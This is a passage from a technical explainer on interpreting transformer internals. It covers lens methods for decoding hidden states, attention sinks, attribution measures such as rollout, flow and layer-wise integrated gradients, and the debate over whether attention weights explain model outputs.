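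Numerical error is a weaker explanation. A longer text changes the size of the matrices, so the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. However, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding could explain a tiny shift but is unlikely to explain paths that Singh and Mueller say "diverge sharply" in deeper layers.

Their own results fit the projection explanation. The tool draws the attention arcs from the attention weights without using t-SNE, so if the states had not changed, the arcs would match and only the projected paths would differ. They noticed that the paths diverged even when the arcs were nearly identical, and concluded that more than attention shapes the states. Subtracting the two sets of vectors before projecting them would settle the question. A difference larger than rounding error would mean that the earlier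 text had changed, or that the software had compared different positions or given them different position numbers.

### Decoding a state into words

Decoding avoids the plane altogether. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own output step to an intermediate state:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l)\big)$$

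Here h_l is the hidden state after layer l, norm is the model's final normalisation, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. The result is a probability for every token. Repeating this at each layer turns the path into a list of words.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives an illustration consistent with how induction heads behave. A twelve-layer model reads A B C A B. At the last B, the token C may enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6, rise through later layers and end up ranked first. An attention heatmap would show a head attending to C, while the decoded path shows C's rank after each layer.

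The logit lens in effect skips the remaining layers, which *U-Space* (2026) describes as approximating them by the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged. The approximation works fairly well near the end of the model, where the remaining layers add little. In earlier layers, the model may store a concept along one direction and only later move it to the direction that W_U reads. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the tuned lens's developers found the logit lens to be biased towards certain tokens, unreliable in early layers and completely ineffective on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

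Their tuned lens corrects for this by training a matrix W_l and a vector b_l for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U(W_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

Training adjusts W_l and b_l so that the decoded probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. This makes the lens better at predicting the output, but can hide the intermediate steps. If a model first computes "nine" and then "seven", training pushes the lens to decode "seven" from the earliest layer possible.

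Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report this problem in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and describe it as skipping ahead to the output. They also found that the trained matrix has almost no effect in early layers. The tuned lens beats the logit lens there only because of b_l, which is the same for every input, so the improvement gives no information about the particular text.

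### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It measures how a small change in an intermediate state would affect the final states, on average:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

The derivative is a Jacobian matrix. Each entry measures how much a small change in one number of the state at position t changes one number of the final state at position t′. The average covers 1,000 text samples, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The readout therefore reflects words the model might write later as well as the next token. If J_l is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens.

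A toy example shows the difference. Suppose W_U reads "cat" from the first coordinate and "dog" from the second, but at some layer the model stores "cat" as (0, 1), and later layers swap the coordinates. The logit lens reads (0, 1) as "dog". The Jacobian lens multiplies by

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which gives (1, 0), or "cat".

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to decode the states at "ook", a piece of the word "crookedly". The readout went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine", then to "seven", and in the final layers to "edly", the next piece of the word. None of the arithmetic appeared in the model's output.

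The researchers also intervened on such states. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Then they replaced the lens direction for the chosen item with that of another item, such as "Soccer" with "Rugby". The new item was among the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. This is better evidence than a readout alone because it shows that changing the decoded direction changes the answer.

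| Lens | How it treats the remaining layers | Preparation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | leaves them out | none | unreliable in early layers |
| Tuned lens | trained map to the final output | training for each layer | may skip intermediate steps |
| Jacobian lens | average effect of a small change | derivatives over sample texts | noisy in early layers, decodes only single tokens |

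*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) treats trained lenses and the Jacobian lens as complementary. A tuned lens is suited to finding when the final answer becomes predictable, and a Jacobian lens to finding what the model represents on the way there. The logit lens also remains useful. Gurnee and colleagues found that it captured much of the same content, though less reliably, and that in Sonnet 4.5 it began to show useful intermediate concepts at about 62% of the model's depth.

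The Jacobian lens has a limited range too. In Sonnet 4.5, it gave meaningful intermediate concepts from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Earlier readouts were mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early states lack such concepts or the lens fails to decode them. Later readouts turned into the next token. The lens also has trouble with words of several tokens. "Blackmail" appeared only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The researchers couldn't make sense of some other readouts.

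Every lens produces a top-ranked word, even for a state unrelated to any word, because softmax always assigns probabilities that add up to 1. Barez and colleagues also point out that the model doesn't necessarily use the words that the logit and tuned lenses can recover from a state.

### A wrong digit in InTraVisTo

*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that decodes states at every position and layer at once. The tool displays the results in a grid with a column for each token position and a row for each layer, with the first layer at the bottom. Each cell shows the most likely decoded token, and its colour shows that token's probability. Unlike an attention heatmap, the grid doesn't compare pairs of positions. The user can also decode only what the attention heads or the MLP added at a given layer.

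Models such as Mistral and Llama use different matrices for reading tokens and predicting them. Brunello and colleagues found that the input matrix decodes early layers better and the output matrix late ones, so the tool blends them by depth without any training:

$$W^{(l)} = \left(1 - \frac{l}{L}\right) W_{\text{in}}^{T} + \frac{l}{L}\, W_{\text{out}}$$

The tool's other main view is a flow diagram in which wider bands represent larger contributions. At each layer, attention's share is the length of its output divided by the sum of that length and the length of the incoming state. If the output has length 2 and the incoming state has length 8, attention's share is 20%. The MLP's share is calculated the same way. The tool works backwards from the prediction, dividing the flow in proportion to these shares. It splits the attention part among earlier positions according to the average weight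 over heads. Because length doesn't depend on direction, an output that cancels part of the state counts as much as one of the same length that reinforces it.

In the worked example, Mistral-7B-Instruct had to reverse the digits of 13843234. It wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, putting a 3 where the 8 should have been. Brunello and colleagues used three steps to look for the error.

- **Confidence.** In the grid, the probability of the chosen digit usually jumps in the late layers. For the wrong 3, the jump came about one layer later than for the correct digits, and the final probability was lower.
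- **The missing 8.** Decoding only the MLP outputs revealed an 8 in the fourth-last layer, around layer 29. In the flow diagram, this MLP contributed 1.7%, while the other contributions at that layer were at least 1.8%. The researchers suggested that the model had computed the correct digit but failed to pass it on.
- **Injection.** They replaced the part of a hidden state that pointed towards "3" with an equal amount of the vector for "8". The model then wrote 432348313, with the 8 in the right place but an extra 3 at the end. (A caption gives the correct eight-digit number, but the grid above it also ends in the extra 3.)

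The case shows how a decoded grid can narrow a search from the whole model to one layer and position, but it doesn't establish the cause of the error. The gap between 1.7% and 1.8% is tiny, and 8 is one of the digits in the prompt, so it might also appear in MLP outputs at positions where the model made no mistake. Injecting "8" would tend to make the model write 8 whether or not the MLP at layer 29 caused the error. A stronger test would be to amplify that MLP's own output and check whether the digit changed.

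### Attention as layout, hidden state as colour

Token graphs show attention and hidden states together, but only for a single layer. In *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B comma-separated lists of three-digit numbers. Some lists were constant, some repeated with a fixed period, and others were chaotic.

In their graphs, each token is a dot. The program averages the attention weights over all heads and both directions, then pulls dots together according to these averages while all dots repel each other. For the colours, it reduces each hidden state to three numbers and uses them as the amounts of red, green and blue. With 500 tokens, these three numbers captured on average 75% of the hidden states' energy, the sum of their squared values.

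Constant and short-period lists produced evenly connected graphs, while chaotic lists produced graphs that split into several tight clusters. The colours added information that the layout lacked. In a list that alternated between two values, the commas split into two colour groups that matched the alternation. All commas are the same token, so the difference must come from the context encoded in their hidden states.

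Position may influence the clusters. The program draws a line between two tokens only if their averaged weight exceeds 2.5/N, or 0.005 for N = 500 tokens. Averaging both directions halves each weight in a causal model, so a line requires an attention weight above 0.01. If every token spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the first 99 tokens would all be connected and later tokens would have no lines. One list that repeated every 64 numbers had a tight cluster within roughly its first 128 tokens, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the model not yet having seen the pattern repeat. Evenly spread attention would also favour a cluster there, but it can't be the whole explanation because graphs for simpler lists of the same length had no comparable cluster.

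A series of these graphs, one per layer, would not be a token trajectory. The program computes the layout separately for each layer, so a dot can move because its attention links changed, even if its hidden state hardly did. It also chooses the three colour directions anew for each layer, so a dot can turn from red to green without much change in its hidden state. Bao and colleagues present the graphs as descriptions and leave open whether the clusters help the model continue a sequence.

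## Does a bright cell mean that the token contributed?

A bright cell alone doesn't show that the token contributed. The heatmap leaves out the length and direction of the value vectors, and after the first layer each position also holds information from other tokens.

### Weight times value

In the worked example, the attention weights for "powers" were 0.61, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.08 on the four tokens. Suppose the tokens' value vectors, after multiplication by the head's output matrix, have lengths of 0.1, 2, 3 and 2 (also invented). Each token adds its weight times its vector, so the length of its contribution is its weight times the vector's length.

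| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.61 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| visualization | 0.08 | 2 | 0.17 |
| em | 0.22 | 3 | 0.67 |
| powers | 0.08 | 2 | 0.17 |

"Data" has the brightest cell and contributes least, less than a tenth as much as "em". In symbols, the contribution of position j to position i in one head is

$$c_{ij} = \lVert A_{ij}\,W_O W_V x_j \rVert = A_{ij}\,\lVert W_O W_V x_j \rVert$$

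Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed this norm-based measure in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight* (2020). They found that although BERT attends heavily to separators, it draws little from such special tokens once the measure includes the length of the vectors. Short value vectors would also explain why Clark and colleagues found BERT's predictions insensitive to small changes in the attention weights on separators.

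The norm-based measure doesn't account for direction. If the vectors from "visualization" and "powers" point in opposite directions, their contributions of 0.17 cancel, and the head's output is the same as if neither token had contributed. A long vector may also point in a direction that later layers hardly use. The measure is therefore good for identifying bright cells that add almost nothing, but a large value doesn't prove that a token affected the prediction.

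### Why heads attend to tokens that add nothing

The weights in a row must sum to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. The head can still leave the residual stream almost unchanged by putting nearly all its weight on a token, called an attention sink, whose value vector is very short.

Vig noticed the pattern in GPT-2 in 2019, but Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named it the "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run language models on very long texts while storing only the keys and values of recent tokens. The models broke down when the first tokens dropped out of memory, and recovered when the software kept just a few of them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 200 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers* and report that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often has the largest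 weight in 98% of heads.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, worked out how short the sink's value vector must be. Suppose a sink s gets at least 1 − ε of the weight, the head's output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V_max. The other tokens together contribute at most εV_max, so the sink's own contribution can't be longer than δ + εV_max. Dividing by the sink's weight gives

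$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon\,V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If the sink gets 97% of the weight, the longest value vector has length 3, and the output has length at most 0.1, then the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.2.

A sink also limits how much the other tokens contribute. Blocking "Data" in the example would make the other tokens' contributions all 2.6 times as large. Deleting a sink can therefore do damage even though the sink adds almost nothing.

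To see whether training produces this solution, Fesser and colleagues trained a single attention head to return some random vectors unchanged and to output zero for the rest. In every run they tested, the head learned a sink with a value vector close to zero, although it could also have spread its weight over many value vectors that cancel each other.

### Two kinds of sink

The same bright column can also come from a token whose value vector is not short. The head then adds roughly the same vector to every position, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. They trained a two-layer model to add a rotated copy of one chosen token to all the others. One layer learned to attend mostly to the chosen token, and the value vectors in that layer had ordinary lengths of around 5.5.

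Measuring the length of the sink's value vector and the rank of the matrix of the head's updates distinguishes the two kinds. The rank is close to 1 when all positions receive the same vector, apart from its scale.

In DINOv2, a vision transformer that treats image patches as tokens, most sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Sinks in the deeper layers had ordinary value vectors and updates with a rank of about 1.

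Interventions supported the distinction. For sinks with short value vectors, setting the vector to zero changed the final patch representations very little, while replacing it with an ordinary vector or blocking attention to the sink changed them much more. For broadcasting sinks, setting the vector to zero had a large effect, but swapping in the same head's sink vector from another image had a much smaller one. The heads therefore seemed to add nearly the same vector for every image, so even a sink that contributes may carry little information about its input.

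Fesser and colleagues also trained a vision model with gates, which let a head shrink its output without using a sink. Sinks with short value vectors fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Someone who only counted bright columns would conclude that gating makes sinks more common but miss that one kind had disappeared. These pretrained and gated models are vision models without a causal mask, so the proportions may differ in language models.

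### Rival explanations

Softmax explains why a head's attention weight must go somewhere, but not why it ends up on a particular token. Su and colleagues describe two other families of explanation. One traces sinks to outliers, such as the extremely large values in a few positions of some tokens' hidden states. The other treats the sink as a built-in bias, with a key that attracts almost every query regardless of the text.

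*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both. The researchers studied ten vision-language models, which process image tokens and text tokens together. Seven had strong sinks among the image tokens. The researchers tested which property best separates these sinks from other image tokens, using a score where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. The size of the hidden state separated them almost perfectly in some models, but its score averaged 80.1 and fell to 25.0 in one version of Gemma 4. The direction of the key scored at least 99.0 in all seven models. Once the average image key is subtracted, the keys of image sinks point the same way as the key of the main text sink.

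They then edited the keys in four of the models. When they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens' combined share of the attention to the image rose from almost nothing to between 91% and 97%. When they removed that key's direction from the real sinks' keys, the sinks' share fell to zero in three models. The fourth, Pixtral, needed an adjustment because its image keys as a whole were offset in that direction. A key can therefore make a cell bright regardless of what the token contains.

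These results favour the bias explanation for how the weight reaches a token, and they show that huge activations are not necessary. They don't conflict with the softmax explanation, which concerns why a head benefits from having a sink. Barbero and colleagues also proposed in 2025 that sinks stop information from different positions mixing too much, which would be another benefit of heads that add little.

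### How much do sinks contribute?

Zhang and colleagues also compared attention with output. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object the question was about and received at least 100 times an even share of the attention to the image. For each model, they measured the layer where these sinks were strongest. A cosine of 1 in the last column means that leaving out the sinks does not change the direction of the attention output.

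| Model | Sinks' share of attention to the image | Length of sinks' contribution ÷ length of full output | Cosine of output with and without sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.02 |

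In the first four models, the sinks' value vectors were less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's. But the first two columns of numbers exaggerate the gap, because one gives the sinks' share of the attention to the image and the other compares the sinks with the entire output. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink receives 74% of the question's attention. If this also holds at this layer, the image tokens together receive at most 26%, and the sinks' 70% of that is at most 18% of all attention, which would be the fair figure to compare with 11%.

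The text sink itself supplied between 0.38 and 0.66 of the output length in the same four models, despite its short value vector. For example, if a head gives 0.97 of its weight to a sink with a value vector of length 0.1, and 0.03 to a word with one of length 2, the contributions are about 0.10 and 0.06. The sink supplies the larger part of the output, but that output is much smaller than what the head could have added. A share of a head's output is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of that output.

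Stronger evidence comes from the models' answers. When Zhang and colleagues edited the keys of the image sinks throughout the model, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points in these four models, and the probabilities of the first output token barely changed. The freed attention went to the text sink, not to the object in question, which is why they call the attention of image sinks "borrowed".

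### What sinks do to the reader of a map

The edit barely changed the answers, but it changed which part of the image looked most important. Before the edit, the most-attended image token was never on the object the question was about in any of the four models. Afterwards, it was on that object for 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. This was because the sinks no longer outranked the object, which had not itself gained attention.

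Zhang and colleagues tested whether this is useful in practice by cropping the most-attended region and showing it to the model again at higher resolution. With Qwen3-VL-8B on one set of questions, the crops missed the object 78% of the time when they came from the original map and 10% of the time when they came from the edited map. Across 28 combinations of model and test, showing the model the crop raised accuracy by 2.9 points with the original maps and by 4.1 points with the edited ones.

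Hiding the brightest cells worked less well than the key edit. In Qwen3-VL-8B, deleting every image token with more than 100 times an even share of attention put the most-attended token on the object in 20% of images, compared with 45% for the key edit. In the three models without strong image sinks, 25% to 86% of these tokens lay on the object, so the rule removed correct tokens along with the sinks. Hiding the first token, as some text tools allow, can also miss the sink. In InternVL3-8B, the text sink is a newline in the instructions before the user's question, so its column would stay bright.

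### Removing sink heads

If a head puts most of its attention on a sink that adds almost nothing, the head may be removable. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, tested this with Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They scored each head by the average weight it gave to the first token, which marks the start of the text, while the model answered multiple-choice questions. They then set the output of the highest-scoring heads to zero, without retraining.

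Removing one such head at a time barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Removing heads with low scores had more varied effects and occasionally caused a clear drop. The table gives results after removing many heads at once. The multiple-choice figures are averages over eight tests, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Pruning ratio | Multiple choice, before → after | Perplexity, before → after | GSM8K at ratio 12.5%, before → after |
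|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.648 → 0.641 | 10.2 → 11.3 | 0.392 → 0.263 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 0.716 → 0.694 | 10.2 → 13.6 | 0.715 → 0.667 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.673 → 0.631 | 7.7 → 20.6 | 0.491 → 0.445 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 0.649 → 0.643 | 17.3 → 19.9 | 0.861 → 0.317 |

Multiple-choice accuracy fell by at most about four points, less than with two standard pruning methods based on the size of weights or activations. But Llama's perplexity nearly tripled, and Qwen3-4B lost almost two thirds of its accuracy on mathematics. The multiple-choice results therefore don't show that the removed heads do nothing.

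Part of the loss may come from how the researchers chose the heads. They scored the heads only on multiple-choice questions, but a head can attend to the sink on one kind of text and do useful work on another. Heads that were idle on those questions may be active when the model works through a calculation step by step. Scoring the heads again on mathematics problems would test this.

Removing a sink head is also different from removing the sink, the marker at the start of the text. Pruning a head sets its output to zero, which changes little if the head was adding little. Removing the marker forces all the heads that relied on it to put their attention weight elsewhere, perhaps on ordinary words with long value vectors. Sok and colleagues note that models trained with the marker perform much worse without it.

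A different softmax could make the sink unnecessary. Miller proposed in 2023 to add a constant to the denominator, so that the weights in a row no longer have to sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Unlike ordinary softmax, this version depends on the absolute level of the scores. For scores of 2, 0, 1 and 0, the weights sum to 0.92. If every score is 10 lower, they sum to about 0.0005, so a head without a good match can output almost nothing. Sok and colleagues caution that their score would no longer identify idle heads in such models, because the first token would not receive the unused weight.

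### Sinks that affect the output

The Gemma 4 rows in the table above show that some sinks contribute a great deal to the output. Most Gemma 4 layers use a sliding window, and in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues the text sink was too far before the question to fall inside that window. A few image tokens received most of the attention to the image instead, but their value vectors were of ordinary length. Their contributions were as long as the whole output or longer, which is possible because other contributions partly cancel them. Without these image tokens' contributions, the output pointed in a very different direction.

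Zhang and colleagues reduced the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261, so that the whole prompt fitted into the window, to test whether the image tokens were receiving attention in place of text outside it. The image's share of the question's attention in these layers fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, and the text before the image received 37–49%. The smaller image also shows less detail, so fitting the prompt into the window was not the only change, but the shift is large enough to make the explanation convincing.

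The evidence about Gemma's answers is less clear. Editing the sinks' keys changed Gemma-4-12B's output substantially on one set of images but hardly at all on another, and Zhang and colleagues haven't explained the difference. The edit also left most of the bright cells in place, so it doesn't show the effect of removing the sinks.

Sinks may also help detect false answers. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) calculated the average weight that each token receives from later positions, which is the column mean of the heatmap. It then trained a simple classifier on the few highest values from every head to recognise false answers from four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In most of the tests, the classifier did better than other detectors based on attention.

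The most-attended token was almost always in the prompt and was typically the marker at the start. Lower-ranked tokens, which the classifier also needed, often came from the model's own answer, especially in mathematics. Although the classifier's only input was attention weights, it relied mostly on tokens that also had long value vectors. Binkowski and colleagues caution that this is an association, and they didn't test whether changing these tokens would affect an answer's accuracy. Calling all these tokens sinks is also debatable, because Su and colleagues reserve the term for tokens with little information, and a heavily attended number in a calculation may be informative enough to justify its weight.

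### What else a position contains

Even a large contribution from a position doesn't mean that the token shown there was important. In an induction circuit, for example, the later head reads from a position that holds information about two tokens, but the heatmap column is labeled with only one.

Take the text "blue car stopped", with one token per word. Suppose a model with two layers of one head each has these attention weights, rounded, with rows and columns in the order of the words:

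$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, "stopped" attends to "car" with a weight of 0.9 and to "blue" with a weight of 0. But most of the attention output at "car" in the first layer came from "blue", so information about the car's colour may still reach "stopped" through "car".

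Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to account for such indirect paths. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. Because each position also keeps its previous state in the residual stream, rollout first averages each matrix with the identity matrix I, which gives every position a weight of 1 on itself:

$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I \qquad\qquad R = \bar{A}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(2)}\bar{A}^{(1)}$$

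For the example, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 & 0 \\ 0.18 & 0.27 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 0.18 in the bottom row comes from the path through "car" (0.45 × 0.4). When a layer has several heads, the method needs one matrix for the whole layer, usually the average over heads.

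Attention flow treats the same averaged matrices as a network of pipes. Each weight is the capacity of one pipe, and an input word's score is the largest flow that can pass between that word and the chosen position in the last layer. Along a single path, the flow can't exceed the smallest capacity. For "blue", the capacities are 0.45 and 0.4, so the flow is 0.4. The scores don't sum to 1, because the method calculates each word's flow separately.

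| Measure for "stopped" | blue | car | stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of layer 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Product of the two matrices without I | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Rollout | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Flow | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Abnar and Zuidema found that both methods agreed better than raw attention with importance scores from gradients and from removing words. In the example, however, adding the identity matrix to account for the residual stream changes "blue" from the most important word for "stopped" to the least important. The equal split between attention and the previous state is an assumption. According to Sok and colleagues, each module's contribution shrinks relative to the residual stream in deeper layers of many current models, so a share of one half would overstate attention's contribution there.

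Rollout also handles attention sinks badly. In a causal model, the first token can attend only to itself, so any attribution that reaches it stays there. Suppose every later position gives 57% of its attention to the first token, the average that Vig and Belinkov measured in GPT-2. After averaging with the identity matrix, each layer leaves 71.5% of a later position's remaining attribution outside the first token. After 12 layers, 0.715¹² ≈ 1.8% is left, so rollout would attribute about 98% of every later position to a token that may contribute almost nothing.

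*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) points out that rollout uses only attention weights and leaves out the size of the value vectors and the MLPs. Flow also uses only attention weights. If the first-layer head's value vector at "blue" were almost zero, both methods would still give "blue" the scores in the table.

### Layer-wise integrated gradients

Suzuki and colleagues measure contributions from the model's computation and not from its attention weights alone. Their method, layer-wise integrated gradients (LIG), builds on an older technique that explains a number f(x) by moving the inputs in a straight line from a baseline x(0) to their actual values. For input number d, it multiplies the distance moved by the average gradient along the way:

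$$\mathrm{IG}_d = \big(x_d - x_d(0)\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x(a))}{\partial x_d}\,da$$

For example, let f be the product of two inputs that move from (0, 0) to (2, 3). Along the path, the gradient for the first input rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so its contribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for the second input averages 1, so its contribution is 3 × 1 = 3. The two contributions add up to the whole change in f, from 0 to 6, as they always do in this technique.

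A head or layer outputs a vector, so Suzuki and colleagues use the distance that this vector moves as f. They calculate how much each token contributes to each head's output, and how much each head contributes to the state after the MLP. They then multiply the two and sum over heads to get a grid of token-to-token contributions, which looks like a heatmap but takes the value vectors and the MLP into account. As a check, they also apply the technique to the whole layer at once and measure how far the resulting grid is from the first.

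The match depended strongly on the baseline. For BERT on 1,700 newspaper sentences, the smallest average distance was 0.214 when the whole-layer calculation started with every token's vector replaced by that of the token under study, and 0.769 when it started from zeros. Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing these distances directly because changing the baseline also changes the scale.

The residual stream may explain part of the gap. When the baseline is zeros, a token's own state contributes to the whole-layer result through the residual stream, but the calculation through the heads holds that path fixed. When the baseline is the token's own vector, its state doesn't change, so this difference disappears. The better match therefore concerns what the other tokens add, and it doesn't show how much of a state the token itself supplies.

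| Measure | Includes value vectors | Includes the MLP | Follows information across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | no | no | no |
| Norm-based measure | yes | no | no |
| Rollout and flow | no | no | yes |
| LIG | yes | yes | no, one layer at a time |

In the one sentence that Suzuki and colleagues show in full, contributions in the first layer come mostly from the token itself and its neighbours. Around layer 4, the distant words "a decline of 19%" contribute to parts of the phrase "The firm's drop in net". From layer 9 to layer 11, the contributions are spread more evenly over the sentence. The researchers haven't measured whether this pattern holds for other sentences. They also tested LIG only on BERT-base, because calculating separate contributions for every head and module takes a lot of computation, and they leave large language models to future work.

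## Do attention weights explain the model's answer?

Measuring what each token contributes takes a lot of computation, so many people look at attention weights instead and conclude that the words with the largest weights led the model to its answer. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about when that conclusion is justified.

Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation should do. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output, from its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. As *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes, an explanation can have either quality without the other. If a model rates a film review as negative and its heatmap highlights "waste", the explanation is plausible because a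 person would pick the same word, but it is faithful only if "waste" lowered the rating. If a model guesses that someone is a surgeon because the biography contains "he", a heatmap that highlights "he" is faithful, but few people would accept the pronoun as a good reason for the guess.

People judge whether an explanation is plausible, but testing whether it is faithful usually requires an experiment on the model, and most of the dispute is about which experiment is fair.

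### Different weights, same answer

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classification and question answering. Their main models put a single attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions. The attention layer took a weighted sum of the LSTM's hidden states, and a final step turned that sum into an answer.

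They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which shows how much a small change in the word affects the output. The other was the change in the output after deleting the word. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.44 means the two measures agree on 72% of pairs. Where the table gives two values, there is one for each class.

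| Dataset | LSTM, gradients | LSTM, deletion | Model without context, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.67 / 0.68 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.07 / 0.21 | 0.06 / 0.20 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.41 / 0.45 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning from two facts (bAbI 2) | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

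The model without context processes each word separately before the attention layer, and its weights agree with the gradients much better than the LSTM's do. In the LSTM, each hidden state also contains information about other words, so a weight on the position of "waste" is also a weight on that information.

A low correlation between attention and another importance measure is hard to interpret without a correct ranking to compare both against. *Order in the Court* (2021) found that established importance measures often disagree with each other too. In Jain and Wallace's LSTMs, gradients and deletion agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by about 0.2 to 0.25 on average, but Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or deletion as ground truth.

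Their better-known experiment left the trained model as it was and replaced only the attention weights. For each text, they searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the output by no more than 0.01 in classification, or 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\beta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \alpha_j \ln\frac{\alpha_j}{m_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \beta_j \ln\frac{\beta_j}{m_j}, \qquad m_j = \frac{\alpha_j+\beta_j}{2}$$

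The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical weights and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for weights that don't overlap at all. Swapping the two largest weights in the "powers" row of the earlier example gives only about 0.10. For many texts, Jain and Wallace found alternative weights that were close to the maximum divergence from the originals but barely changed the prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 both times. Shuffling the weights at random often changed the prediction little as well.

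In some cases, such as when the model detected diabetes in a hospital record, changing the weights did change the answer, probably because a few words, like the name of the disease, are strong evidence. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that the model might never produce the alternative weights by itself.

### Removing the most attended items

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested whether attention weights at least correctly rank the attention layer's inputs by importance. Serrano and Smith set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, choosing among five or ten possible answers.

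The ranking can fail. For example, suppose a model reads three sentences and gives a positive rating if the weighted sum of their evidence is above 0.

| Sentence | Attention weight | Evidence for "positive" | Weight × evidence |
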